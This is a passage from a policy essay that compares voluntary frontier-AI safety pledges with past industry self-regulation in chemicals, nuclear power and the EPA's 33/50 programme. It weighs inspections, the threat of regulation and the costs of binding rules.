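Voluntary AI safety arrangements are too new to have long-term results, but other American industries have regulated themselves for decades. The chemical industry's trade association started its Responsible Care program in 1988, four years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on subjects such as pollution and accident prevention. The association did not penalise members that ignored the codes, and for more than a decade it did not require outside certification.

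Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known study of the programme in 2000. They compared about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires from factories. Members' facilities improved more slowly than those of non-members. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than others in their sector, whereas the usual concern about selection is that better performers are more likely to join. A company with a poor record may have had more to gain from the programme's reputation.

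Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to remove the selection effect statistically. In a 2013 study of 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 69%.

The difference may arise because an accident can injure a company's own staff and close its plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI companies may be better at preventing failures that embarrass them than at limiting risks that the public bears.

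No regulator enforced the Responsible Care codes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced separate pollution laws against members and non-members alike.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear operators built a much stricter scheme. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

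Reactor safety improved a great deal. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because every operator joined, which left no non-members for comparison. Over the same period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules and operators gained experience.

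The commission licenses reactors and can shut them down, which gives INPO's advice more weight. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly criticised the company's management, and the company's top executives left.

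Two sets of inspectors can still miss a serious problem, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

### The EPA's 33/50 programme

The 33/50 programme resembles the White House pledges more closely, because the government asked companies for a promise that no law required. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies signed up, and the country reached the 50% target a year early.

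The EPA measured the fall from 1988, so it includes reductions made before the programme began. To isolate the programme's effect, Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon studied chemical companies and adjusted for differences between those that joined and those that did not. In 1999 they reported that taking part had significantly reduced releases between 1991 and 1993. They also found that companies joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid liability and future regulation.

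Later researchers have disagreed about the result. In 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna found no effect once they allowed for the existing downward trend. Gamper-Rabindran noted that federal law was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. When she left those two out, she found no reduction in several major industries, so some of the voluntary programme's apparent success came from a binding rule.

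The EPA ran the programme, collected the mandatory emissions reports, and could regulate many of the same chemicals under the Clean Air Act.

### When self-regulation works

| | Responsible Care | INPO | 33/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members? | No, more than 100 | Yes, a few dozen at most | No, about 1,300 |
| Shared reputation? | To some extent, after Bhopal | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Little |
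| Outside checks? | None on the codes at first | Regular inspections | Public emissions reports, but no inspections under the programme |
| Credible threat of regulation? | Weak for the codes | Strong | Moderate |

Only INPO met all four conditions, and its industry made the clearest safety gains of the three. Three cases are too few to show which condition mattered most or whether all four are necessary, but they suggest what to look for in frontier AI.

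Frontier AI has few leading developers, and the Accord needed only six companies' signatures. However, a company can train a powerful model without anyone's permission, whereas running a nuclear reactor requires a federal licence. Even if all six signatories met a high standard, another developer could ignore it. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, neither of which has signed the Accord.

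AI companies share a reputation to some extent. After the Hugging Face hack, the FTC sent demands to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But AI companies also compete directly, and one can gain customers when a rival has a safety scandal. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping each other.

The changes to the pause pledges make this worse, because a company whose AI safeguards depend on its competitors' conduct can relax them in response to a careless rival. Nuclear operators, by contrast, pressed their weakest member to improve because its failure could hurt them all.

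Frontier AI companies fall furthest short on outside inspection. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit, which is easier to arrange than external audit. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. It also noted that some external testing of OpenAI's models finished only after the models had been widely used inside the company.

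Companies can also withdraw access they gave voluntarily. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that both companies might keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute. For Anthropic, it was the second refusal in a month. The outside auditors due under the Accord by the end of December could partly make up for any access that companies withhold, depending on what the auditors can inspect.

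INPO's inspections would be hard to copy, because a Google engineer who inspected OpenAI would see a competitor's secrets. An independent body could avoid this problem. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American brokers. That authority can fine or expel brokers under SEC oversight, so an AI version would probably need a statute to have similar power.

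The threat of regulation seems to influence AI companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Over roughly the same period, all of them except xAI weakened their pledges to pause, which no American law required them to keep. The timing does not prove that the law caused the difference, but it is consistent with the record of the older schemes.

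For now, state attorneys general pose a more immediate threat than Washington, where President Trump opposes federal safety legislation.

### What binding rules cost

Binding rules can take years to write and revise. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to issue a workplace safety standard, and 19 years in the slowest case. AI can change a lot in seven years. Seven years before the White House Accord, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page.

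A company can change a voluntary framework in days. This helps when a new danger appears, but companies can also use that flexibility to weaken their promises, as the pause pledges show. Statutes take longer to change, which gives some protection against that.

Compliance can be expensive, especially for small companies. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev examined the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on internal financial controls, which smaller listed companies could at first postpone. He compared companies on either side of the size limit and found that the rules made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress had intended, but that the costs reduced the market value of small companies. The state frontier AI laws limit this problem by placing most duties on large developers.

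Aviation offers some evidence that people are less candid with an agency that can punish them. In the 1970s, pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976, and the FAA agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots reported promptly. The system still runs alongside a binding duty to report accidents. AI regulators could likewise require reports of serious incidents and provide a protected channel for reporting near misses.
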